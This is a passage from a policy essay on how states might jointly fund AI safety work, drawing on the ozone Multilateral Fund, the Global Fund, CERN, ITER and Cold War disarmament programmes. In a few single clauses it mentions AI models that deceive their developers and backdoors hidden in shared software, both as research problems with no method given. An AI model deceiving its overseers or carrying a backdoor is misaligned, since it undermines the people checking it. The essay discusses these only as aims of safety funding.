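A ceiling on each member's share limits the damage when one of them leaves, but it can also prevent a deal. In the four-state example, A has to cover about 45% of any larger programme, because the others would not make up the difference if it paid less. If a rule limited A to 22%, no total would leave all four better off. The states can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to a joint fund, rather than to the whole research programme. B, C and D could pay $26 million, $16 million and $8 million into the fund, and A could pay in $14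 million and spend $36 million through its own institute. Total spending would still be $100 million, and A would pay half of it but contribute just under 22% of the fund. The others would have to check that A spent the $36 million on research they could use.

Ceilings are useful for gifts as well. Curl recommends three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. An organisation should require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit the share of a programme's budget that any one donor can provide, and decide beforehand which restrictions donors may place on their gifts. For example, it might let a donor restrict a gift to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in the donor's own country. These rules would stop one donor from controlling a programme, though the organisation might also have to turn away money for a good project that only one donor likes.

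### Charging developers

Some international organisations earn part of their income. The International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of its standards. Curl proposes that an AI body could charge developers for audits. If about 45 companies each paid around $200,000 a year, the fees would raise roughly $10 million annually. That could help pay for inspections, but it would cover only 1% of a $1 billion research fund. Member states would also have to pass laws requiring the audits.

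A levy could raise much more, and there is already an international levy on companies. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds charge companies that receive oil according to how much they receive. Each member state must report every year who is liable to pay and how much oil they received (IOPC Funds, 2025). In the Supplementary Fund, each state's contributions must cover at least a million tonnes, and the government pays the difference if its companies receive less. An AI levy could work the same way, with governments identifying the developers and reporting their compute, and the fund sending the bills. But oil deliveries are easier to count than compute, and companies have less reason to keep them secret.

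*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a levy for a narrower purpose. Leading AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund for independent assessments of their models. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. The four largest American technology companies have since planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. If all of that spending counted, the same rate would raise about $360 million, which is more than all publicly reported spending on AI safety work, and a rate of 0.14% would raise $1 billion.

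A charge on capital spending, however, would fall on companies that build data centres, while a developer that rents them might owe almost nothing. Charging for the compute used to train and run large models would avoid this problem, but the fund would need to find out how much each developer used.

Koivula and Tlaie are most concerned about who pays the assessor. They point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Under their plan, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company could not replace an assessor for reporting problems. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would also rotate assessors that work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

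This is much better than letting each developer hire its own auditor, as the companies that signed the White House Accord are supposed to do. But the companies would still have influence over the fund as a whole. They could ask for weak standards, or threaten to stop paying if the assessors were too strict. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money, which would let companies shape the rules from the beginning. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to stop paying. Governments could also keep companies off the committees that choose assessors while still consulting them on technical questions.

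Even a compulsory levy tied to AI spending would also give the people running the fund a financial reason not to recommend a slowdown in development. Koivula and Tlaie like that the fund would grow with the pace of development, but this means it would shrink if development slowed. A reserve, or a fixed minimum payment for each company, would reduce this conflict of interest.

Developers may also offer to contribute compute instead of cash, much as members of the fusion project ITER supply components. Suppose a developer owes $20 million and offers credits with a list price of $20 million. It sells the same service to large customers for $12 million, and the fund's researchers need only two-thirds of it. The credits therefore save the fund $8 million, so the fund should reduce the developer's bill by that amount and collect the other $12 million in cash. The developer's cost of providing the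 credits doesn't affect this calculation, although it may explain why the developer prefers to contribute them.

The fund should value compute credits when researchers use them, because prices can change after the pledge and some credits may expire unused. It should also limit how much of their share contributors can pay in compute, since the fund needs money for salaries. Credits for a developer's own models may let the developer see which tests researchers are running on those models.

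## How have international funds for health and the environment performed?

States already pay jointly to protect the ozone layer, fight epidemics and slow climate change. The ozone fund has come closest to achieving its goal. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has helped far more people directly but must persuade donors to renew their funding every three years. The Green Climate Fund has been slow to spend its money, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has little say in how most of its money is spent. All four faced cuts in 2025 or 2026.

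### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries got more time than rich ones, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help them. It pays their incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to switch to a safer gas, but would have spent $1 million replacing old machines anyway, the fund would pay $2 million. It doesn't pay for the foreign-owned part of a business, so TEAP's *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026), in which the treaty's technical panel estimates how much the fund needs, takes 15% off manufacturing costs.

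An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects. If it can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can push a decision through alone. The treaty's members also have a strong habit of deciding by consensus. When two countries wanted the same committee seat in 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) warned that a vote would be the first in the treaty's 40-year history, and the members settled the matter without one.

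Countries outside the treaty face a ban on trading the controlled gases with members, so their manufacturers risk losing both suppliers and customers. In November 2025, members imposed a similar penalty on one of their own when they suspended North Korea's right to trade with them in HCFCs, a family of gases that replaced some of the most damaging ones. It was the first such suspension, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

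The Montreal Protocol has had very good results. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances and the ozone layer is recovering, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Protocol's Multilateral Fund is only partly responsible, because rich countries made many of these cuts at their own expense. The fund has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 developing countries, and 87% of the projects are complete.

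This did not take a huge budget. The rounds that TEAP lists add up to about $5.2 billion of new money that donors agreed to contribute for 1991 to 2026, or roughly $145 million a year. Publicly reported spending on AI safety work is already higher, though a dollar bought more in the 1990s. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that firms in Brazil are also converting entire product lines at their own expense, beyond what the fund pays for. That claim comes from UNIDO, which runs many of the projects and has an interest in making them look good.

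The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment also requires countries to cut back HFCs, which replaced the older gases. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The fund's budget rose sharply to help pay for this work and has now fallen. The table shows its last four funding rounds in millions of dollars, with interest included in the totals.

| Round | New contributions | Carried over | Total |
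|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 34 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 429 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The $360 million agreed in November 2026 is the smallest amount of new money in any round since 1994. The panel had estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the $695 million budget covers 41% to 57% of the need. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates complained the sum did not reflect what developing countries will need.

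Donors had a reasonable reply. At the July talks, Australia and the United States said that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained about the large sum left over. The panel had based its estimates on the consumption the treaty allows, although some countries consume less. It had also assumed that 19 developing countries would soon ratify the Kigali Amendment, an assumption it admitted was optimistic. But unspent money can also mean the fund approves projects too slowly. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called the underspending a missed opportunity and a failure to treat climate change as urgent in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The panel's estimate is probably too high, but cutting new contributions by almost a third seems to go further than correcting for that.

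### The Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002. Governments, foundations and companies pledge money in three-year rounds called replenishments. The fund assigns each eligible country an amount based mainly on its income and how many people have the three diseases. A national committee, which includes officials, charities and people living with the diseases, then writes a proposal. Independent specialists on the fund's Technical Review Panel judge whether the proposal is likely to work, and can send it back for changes before the board approves a grant.

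The Global Fund's board has 20 votes, split equally between donors and a group made up of recipient governments, charities and affected communities. Even the largest donor can't block a decision alone. In February 2026 the board set aside $260 million for special priorities such as expanding access to new health products. Djoko Kamgain, in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, cites well-placed sources who said the United States did not support this decision.

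In *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026), the Global Fund estimates that its partnership has saved 72 million lives since 2002. The estimate depends on a model of how many people would have died otherwise, and it includes the effects of poor countries' own spending. The number of people treated is easier to check. The fund reported treating 25.6 million people with HIV and 7.4 million with tuberculosis in 2024, and it provides nearly two-thirds of international money for tuberculosis and more than half for malaria, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026). Even if the 72 million is far too high, few international funds have a better record.

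The Global Fund's weakness is that donors can pledge less each round and pay late. It sought $18 billion in its latest round and ended with $12.64 billion, about 30% short. Human Rights Watch found in January 2026 that nine of the ten leading donors had reduced their pledges. Japan's fell by more than half and Germany's by more than a quarter, while Norway's rose slightly, from $193.2 million to $195.7 million. France and the European Commission pledged nothing at the pledging summit. Slow payment of earlier pledges had already led the fund to cut $1.43 billion from existing grants in 2025.

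The United States made the Global Fund's income depend even more on other donors by matching their contributions. It promised up to $6 billion for 2023 to 2025, giving one dollar for every two from everyone else. The others pledged about $9.8 billion, so the American commitment fell to roughly $4.9 billion, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an advocacy group. The same rule applies to the $4.6 billion the United States pledged in November 2025, according to RESULTS's *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* (2025).

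If the $12.64 billion total counts that American pledge in full, the other donors have promised about $8 billion, which would release only about $4 billion of American money and reduce the total to around $12.1 billion. The match was meant to encourage other donors to give, and perhaps it did, but it also means the fund loses $3 billion for every $2 billion they cut.

The Global Fund's board has approved $10.78 billion for grants to countries in the new round, according to allAfrica. It is giving priority to the poorest countries with the most disease and wants middle-income countries to fund their own programmes sooner. Ibrahim judged in *The Global Fund at a Crossroads* that the replenishment is substantial but too small to sustain the fund's current approach.

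### The Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and prepare for a hotter climate. Its board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones, much the same balance as the Multilateral Fund's committee. But the Green Climate Fund's task is far wider. It might pay for solar power in one country, sea walls in another and drought insurance in a third, so it has no single measure of success comparable to the Multilateral Fund's tonnes of gas.

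Governments pledged about $10 billion when the Green Climate Fund first raised money in 2014. The United States promised $3 billion but had paid only $1 billion when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. President Biden's government paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more. The second Trump administration cancelled the unpaid $4 billion in 2025 and withdrew from the fund in January 2026. In total, the United States had paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it had promised. These pledges depended on later decisions by the president and Congress, and the fund had no practical way to collect them.

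The fund was slow to pay out the money it did receive. To propose a project, a bank, ministry or charity must first be accredited by showing that it can manage money properly and prevent social and environmental harm. Accreditation often took years, and was hardest for small national organisations with few lawyers and accountants. Each project then needed a separate approval and a legal agreement. By 2024 the fund had paid out well under half of the money it had approved, although part of that gap is normal because large projects receive their money in stages.

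The Green Climate Fund's own evaluation unit has repeatedly criticised its accreditation process as slow. The board approved a new accreditation system in 2025, and the fund's *GCF Reform Journey* also lists an option for organisations to seek approval for just one project. Neither reform has run long enough to show whether projects will be as good with fewer checks beforehand.

Donors and recipients also disagree about who should pay. In July 2026, the board agreed to start raising money for 2028 to 2031, but only after a heated argument in which developed countries wanted to widen the group of contributors, according to *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026). The board has also looked at ways to get more out of its existing money. Some developing countries fear that this could raise interest rates on the fund's loans, according to IIED's *Putting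 pledges into practice*.

Newer and smaller climate funds have found it no easier to raise money, and donors seem more willing to start a fund than to replenish it. The Adaptation Fund sought $300 million at the 2025 climate talks and received $134.93 million in pledges. The fund for loss and damage, which helps countries harmed by climate change, had pledges of $817 million, but only $16 million of that was new in 2025, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

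### The World Health Organization

The WHO mainly sets health standards, advises governments and coordinates the response to epidemics, whereas the other three bodies mainly give out money. Most of its income is voluntary, and donors attach conditions to most of that. Donors may pay for polio vaccination and leave too little for laboratory standards or epidemic alerts, which everyone needs but few governments can use to impress voters.

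The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed this problem. An outside review found the WHO had reacted too slowly and lacked the money and staff for a large emergency. After Covid-19, another independent panel recommended that dues cover two-thirds of the WHO's core budget. In 2022, members agreed instead to raise the share gradually to one half by around 2030, and they have begun to pay more.

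The United States had supplied 15% to 20% of the WHO's income. President Trump announced in January 2025 that the country would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later with about $260 million in dues unpaid. In May 2025 the members raised dues by 20% but cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The WHO had to reduce its staff by roughly a fifth.

Higher dues would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, since the United States stopped paying its dues as well as its voluntary contributions. The other members could replace some of the money more easily than some of the information. A country that leaves may still choose to share warnings of an outbreak, but the WHO can no longer hold it to the duties of membership, so the other members are less protected even if they make up the entire budget.

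### Paying before a pandemic strikes

A fund that pays for protection against a rare disaster may go years without visible results. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began in 2017, with money from governments and foundations, to develop vaccines for diseases that drug companies saw little profit in. In 2018, it agreed to fund work at the University of Oxford on a vaccine against MERS, a dangerous illness caused by a coronavirus. When another coronavirus caused Covid-19, the Oxford researchers could adapt a design they already knew.

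CEPI can claim only part of the credit for the Oxford Covid-19 vaccine, because the Oxford group had other funders and its method was older than CEPI. The case still shows why it can be worthwhile to fund general methods before anyone knows the exact threat. It also shows that developing a vaccine doesn't guarantee its distribution, since many poor countries waited far longer than rich ones for doses.

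CEPI then sought $3.5 billion for its next five years, and raised about $1.5 billion at a summit in March 2022. It seemed a very good time to ask, because Covid-19 was still killing people every day and the organisation had recently proved useful. A disaster therefore doesn't seem to guarantee money for preventing the next one, though governments may have thought they had already spent enough on the pandemic.

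The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps poorer countries prepare for pandemics by funding better laboratories, training for health workers and outbreak detection. It initially raised about $2 billion, while the WHO and the World Bank had estimated the gap in international funding at roughly $10 billion a year. Evaluators can check whether a new laboratory works, but they would struggle to show that it had prevented a pandemic.

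### Which differences go with success

Five features seem to help: a narrow task, measurable output, few key producers, a cheap solution and a private gain from joining. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each one applies.

| Feature | Multilateral Fund | Global Fund | Green Climate Fund | WHO | CEPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Fairly | No | No | Yes |
| Measurable output | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Vaccines, but not disasters avoided |
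| Few key producers | Yes | For some drugs and tests | No | No | Fairly |
| Cheap solution | For most uses | Yes, for many treatments | For some projects | Varies | No |
| Private gain from joining | Access to trade and money | Mainly for recipients | Mainly for recipients | Information and advice | Influence and some access to vaccines |

The two funds with the clearest results, the Multilateral Fund and the Global Fund, do best on the first two features. Measurable output also helps explain why the Global Fund could ask for $18 billion, because it can tell donors roughly how many patients their money will treat. But good results did not protect it from the cuts of 2025 and 2026, when donors under pressure at home reduced their payments to effective and ineffective organisations alike.

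Five bodies are far too few to work out how much each feature matters, especially since several features tend to occur together. For example, progress is easier to measure when a body's task is narrow. The bodies also had different aims and started at different times. Comparisons within the history of the ozone treaty are more useful.

### Was the ozone problem just easier?

A sceptic can make a good case that almost any reasonable treaty would have saved the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had been the only country to cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, its benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. In the four-state example, the United States would be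 a state A that valued the good so highly that free riding by the others hardly mattered.

The makeup of the CFC industry also made agreement easier than usual. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, the main gases that damage the ozone layer. It could expect to sell the replacements, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Governments negotiating about carbon dioxide, by contrast, have to deal with nearly every business and household.

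The treaty's failures also support the sceptic, because the same members made slower progress wherever substitutes were poor. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a gas for putting out fires, because there are no effective alternatives, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions to use the fumigant methyl bromide for more than ten years after it was due to be phased out.

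China and India, however, stayed out until rich countries offered to pay. Both expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerators, and neither had caused much of the damage. The Multilateral Fund lists its first budget as $160 million, while TEAP puts it at $240 million. The difference is probably the $80 million that donors had agreed to add if more countries joined, chiefly China and India. Both joined within two years of the 1990 deal. It is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the threatened trade ban, but both were part of the treaty's design.

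HFCs provide a second test, because the same gases came under two treaties. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, covered HFCs but set no limits on them for developing countries. Payments under it for destroying one of these gases, HFC-23, were so generous that some factories had a reason to produce more of it. In 2016, the Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, with limits for every member and money for the poorer ones. By July 2026, 173 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. Because HFCs harm the climate, a country that cuts them shares the benefit with all others, much as it does when it cuts carbon dioxide.

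This comparison is imperfect because companies had much better substitutes in 2016 than in 1997, and some of them wanted new rules that would favour their products. Cutting HFCs is also much cheaper than giving up coal and oil. The voting rule cannot explain much on its own, since the Green Climate Fund also gives developed and developing countries equal numbers of seats.

Institutional design only partly explains the Montreal Protocol's success. Rich countries would probably have cut most of their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals anyway, because the benefits were so large and the costs so small. The design mattered much more in bringing in developing countries, whose growing use could otherwise have cancelled out many of the gains.

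### How far this applies to AI safety work

AI safety work as a whole is at least as broad as the Green Climate Fund's task, since it covers everything from detecting deceptive models to making society more resilient. A joint fund could choose a narrower goal, such as paying only for methods of checking safety commitments, or for safeguards that stop models from helping people make biological weapons. It would then find it much easier to show donors what their money had achieved than a fund that promises to make AI safe. The ozone treaty began with a few gases and added more as its members came to trust the system.

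The largest difference between AI safety and the ozone case is measurement. A tonne of a given gas is the same in every country, and scientists can detect leaks by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of CFC-11 had risen when they should have been falling, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. The system still has gaps. Countries' figures for HFC-23 don't match what scientists find in the atmosphere, according to KT Press. AI safety has no standard unit, and there is no equivalent of air sampling to check it. States may be able to count large computing clusters, but a cluster's size is little indication of whether the models trained on it are safe.

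The small number of producers is more encouraging. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer firms for advanced chips. Governments could bring all the leading developers together, as they did with the makers of CFCs. However, anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it for download, and later developers may need less compute to match it. The advantage of having few producers could therefore disappear in a few years, whereas chemical plants remain expensive to build and fairly hard to hide.

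Dangerous AI systems have no general substitute that does the same job safely at a similar price. Some safeguards are cheap, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. But nobody has a reliable solution to other problems, such as making sure that a highly capable model is not deceiving its developer. For these problems, a fund would have to act more like CEPI and pay several teams to look for methods before anyone needs them. Once a method worked, the fund could act more like the Multilateral Fund and help developers with less money adopt it.

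A fund would find it much harder to cover incremental costs for the leading AI developers. Suppose a developer earns $24 billion a year from its newest model and delays the next one by a month to fix a fault. It might claim that the delay cost it $2 billion, which is twice the yearly budget of the $1 billion fund discussed earlier. The real cost could be much lower, because many customers would buy the new model a month later, but the fund couldn't easily prove that. Taxpayers would also object to giving public money to some of the world's richest companies. In the ozone treaty, the countries that needed persuading were mostly poor, so a modest payment could change their decision. The most important holdouts on AI may be rich, and persuading them will probably take rules or the threat of losing something. Payments would work better for smaller developers and poorer countries.

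Countries also need a reason to join, and shared compute or test results would do little to attract those that lead in AI. The ozone trade ban was a serious threat because the main producers had already joined the treaty. A ban on selling AI chips to non-members would be as serious a threat only if the United States and the few other places that design and make advanced chips joined first. If they stayed out, a fund could still support research and help other countries adopt safeguards, but it would have little leverage over the developers whose models matter most.

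## How have joint science and disarmament programmes performed?

AI safety work may need machines that no one wants to fund alone, and cooperation between governments that distrust each other. CERN and ITER, two joint science projects, have experience building such machines. Two programmes from the 1990s spent Western money in the former Soviet Union, one to destroy weapons and the other to keep their designers in civilian work.

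### CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member has one vote, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt a budget. In theory, the 17 smallest contributors, which together pay less than 23% of the dues, could impose a budget on the eight largest. They have good reason not to, since a large member can leave. But a member that gives notice must stay until the end of the following financial year, so the others have at least a year to adjust.

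The convention also discourages free riding by requiring states that join late to help pay for equipment the others have already bought. Members can stay out of some programmes and pay only for those they join. The laboratory does no military work and publishes its results, and its staff may not take instructions from any government.

Physicists at CERN discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States started building a larger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN's members pay dues under a treaty, and a government that stops supporting it can withdraw only its own share. This may help protect long projects, but one comparison can't prove it, especially as the estimated cost of the American machine had more than doubled. CERN has had trouble with costs too, and asked members for an advance on their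 dues as spending on a new collider rose in the 1980s, according to The Scientist's *CERN Asks For Advance*.

CERN has often been patient with members that couldn't pay, though its patience has limits. It reduced Spain's contributions by 50%, 35% and 20% for 1964, 1965 and 1966. When Spain asked for another reduction, of 35% from 1967 onwards, the finance committee refused, and Spain left at the end of 1968, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. It returned in 1983.

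Greece has needed help for much longer. In 1993 it was paying 40% of its full dues, and the other members expected it to clear its debts within 18 months, according to CERN's *Resolution on the Greek Contribution* (1993). *Introduction to the Greek Participation at CERN* (Foudas, 2023) puts its debt in 2016 at 33.9 million francs. That was almost three years' dues, and members normally lose their vote when they owe more than two years' worth. CERN let Greece repay the debt in 15 yearly instalments. It also cut Greece's dues by 15% for 2017 to 2019, but Greece has to pay back the difference with indexation, and its last payment is due in December 2034.

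CERN has waived the full contribution of Ukraine, an associate member, every year since 2023, after waiving half of its 2022 contribution. But both countries' dues are small, so these cases are weak evidence of how CERN would cope if Germany stopped paying.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Europe bears 45.6% of the cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear 9.1% each, mostly by supplying components instead of cash, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* reports that these components make up more than 80% of the project's cost.

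Contributing in kind lets governments spend the money at home, where their own companies learn from the work. But Michel Claessens argues in Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* ("How Russia came to collaborate on the largest thermonuclear reactor") that the work was divided inefficiently because every country wanted to make critical components. Six of the seven members make parts of the magnets. Russia, Japan and Europe share the exhaust system, and India and the United States share the cooling system.

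The steel vessel that will hold ITER's fusion reaction has nine sectors. South Korea made four and Europe five, and workers have to position them to within millimetres before welding them together. Repairs to the sectors' edges took three years and ended in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* ("A key part of the ITER fusion reactor took 16 years to assemble, but now it has arrived").

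Engineers also found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes of the vessel's heat shield. They decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and removed a section of the reactor that was already installed, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* ("35 countries united and built a 23,000-tonne giant machine but cannot run it").

The cracks came from chlorine left by silver plating combined with stress from bending and welding, so they could also have occurred in a project with a single owner. But a single owner can withhold payment from a supplier or hire another one. ITER's central office has much less power over a member that makes a part and pays for it itself.

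The table combines dates from those two articles with the earlier schedules in World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*.

| Schedule | First plasma or experiments | Start of deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The last column is the fairer measure of delay, because the 2016 plan aimed for a quick, largely symbolic first plasma, while the 2024 plan starts with proper research. Deuterium and tritium will fuel the reactor's main experiments, which are now 13 years late.

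Nobody has a reliable figure for ITER's cost. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported a rise from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion, with roughly €5 billion still to add. Antena 3, citing the Congressional Research Service, reported an increase from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the total at $65 billion, while ITER still used a figure of $22 billion (Physics Today, *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project*, 2018). Each member pays for its own components at its own prices, so no single set of accounts covers the whole project.

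The project has been doing better recently. In July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of the nine vessel modules into place almost half a year early, though only by the schedule ITER reset in 2024. Money is now the more pressing problem. *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), by the European Union staff association Renouveau & Démocratie, quotes the director-general's warning that the organisation would be short of about €170 million a year, or a fifth of its income. He expected to cut 6% to 8% of posts, and managers planned to postpone work on about 20 systems. The association was fighting the job cuts, so its complaints about management need some caution, but it took these figures from internal messages. ITER (2026) did not mention the shortfall when it announced the outcome of the council meeting that ordered the cuts.

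### Paying to destroy a former enemy's weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons lay in four new states that had little money to guard or dismantle them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on the problem. Their Cooperative Threat Reduction programme later received several hundred million dollars in a typical year, and American contractors ran much of the work.

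By 2013 the programme's official count included more than 7,600 deactivated strategic warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles and more than 30 scrapped submarines. The deactivated warheads had been removed from their missiles but not necessarily destroyed. Russia dismantled warheads itself, out of the Americans' sight. It would have eliminated some of the missiles anyway, because a 1991 arms treaty already required it to reduce its launchers.

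The programme probably made more difference in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. The Stimson Center attributes their decisions to American diplomacy and promises of assistance. Ukraine, which had inherited the world's third-largest arsenal, also received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in 1994. Russia broke them when it seized Crimea in 2014. The programme's money had paid for dismantling weapons, but it could not make Russia honour the assurances.

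The American and Russian governments negotiated access in stages. A general agreement in 1992 exempted the aid from Russian taxes, protected contractors from lawsuits and let American officials examine how Russia was using the equipment, usually with 30 days' notice. Further agreements covered particular kinds of work. Inspectors could check fairly easily that a missile had been destroyed, because they could see the pieces, but bomb material was much harder to check. The United States spent more than $300 million on a secure store for it at Mayak, in the Urals, but the two governments never agreed on how Americans could confirm that the material inside had come from weapons.

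The United States also wasted programme money by relying on an informal promise. It spent nearly $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of fuel from scrapped missiles, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Afterwards, American officials sought binding commitments before paying for new buildings.

Russia announced in 2012 that it would let the general agreement expire the following year. It could now afford the work itself, and its officials disliked the liability terms and American access to sensitive sites. Some work on securing nuclear material continued under a narrower arrangement, but Russia stopped most of it at the end of 2014, after the West imposed sanctions over Crimea.

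### Paying weapons scientists directly

Many Soviet weapons scientists lost most of their income in the 1990s, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It started funding projects in 1994 and eventually supported tens of thousands of scientists.

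Teams that included former weapons scientists applied for grants by proposing civilian research projects, often with a foreign partner. The team's own government had to consent, then the funding governments reviewed the science and the security risks, and the centre's board approved the grant. Each funding government chose which projects it would pay for, so the centre pooled administration more than money. This made it easier for governments with different priorities to take part.

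The centre paid scientists tax-free, into their own bank accounts, for the time they had worked. Russian institutes were often months late with wages, and a director who controlled the grant could have spent it on heating bills or misused it. Direct payment also gave funders a record of who had done the work, and the centre could visit laboratories and audit project accounts.

A programme can record hours accurately and still pay the wrong people. In 2007, US government auditors examined a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid by the projects they reviewed had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes also said the money helped them recruit younger scientists, so the programme may have helped keep weapons institutes running.

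In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to test whether Western grants affected their willingness to work in rogue states. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the grant programmes were working.

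This is encouraging, but the grants were not randomly assigned. Scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects or liked the West more. Those who hoped for another grant also had a reason to give a reassuring answer. And considering a job abroad is not the same as taking one. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen.

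Even a large change in average attitudes might not remove the danger. The US National Academies warned that one or two people could do serious damage, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Scientists can also share knowledge without moving abroad, either online or while travelling. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre, which moved to Kazakhstan after the withdrawal took effect in 2015.

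### Can rivals pay for work on each other's soil?

The two disarmament programmes show that a country can spend money inside a former enemy's borders when both fear the same outcome and the recipient badly needs the money. Both conditions held in Russia in the 1990s. The United States and China may both fear an AI disaster, but neither is short of research money, so a foreign grant would buy little access or influence.

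The history is also a reason to favour work whose benefits last after cooperation ends. Russia closed its sites to Americans in 2014 but couldn't restore the submarines it had already cut up. A published method for testing AI models is similarly hard to take back, whereas a developer can switch off a model's safeguard when the funding stops.

ITER avoids some of the difficulty by letting each member do most of its spending at home. Russia still makes magnets and heating equipment for it despite the war in Ukraine and European sanctions. ITER's rules do not allow members to expel each other, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026) ("Why Moscow still has a role in Europe's ITER fusion project"). ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says no member's parts are indispensable, but replacing them could cause delays. CERN, which depended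 less on Russia and never had it as a member, ended most of its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024. Mutual dependence can keep a project going when relations are bad, but it also lets each member delay the others.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that joint work on AI could make it more dangerous in general, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let someone hide a backdoor in shared software. They think research on ways to verify commitments and on shared protocols may be the most suitable for cooperation. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is a precedent.

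Paying individual foreign scientists is less attractive now, because a Chinese researcher on an American government grant, or an American on a Chinese one, could easily come under suspicion at home. It seems more practical for each government to pay its own researchers to work on an agreed problem and publish the results, or for both to support a laboratory in a third country.

### Would a "CERN for AI safety" work?

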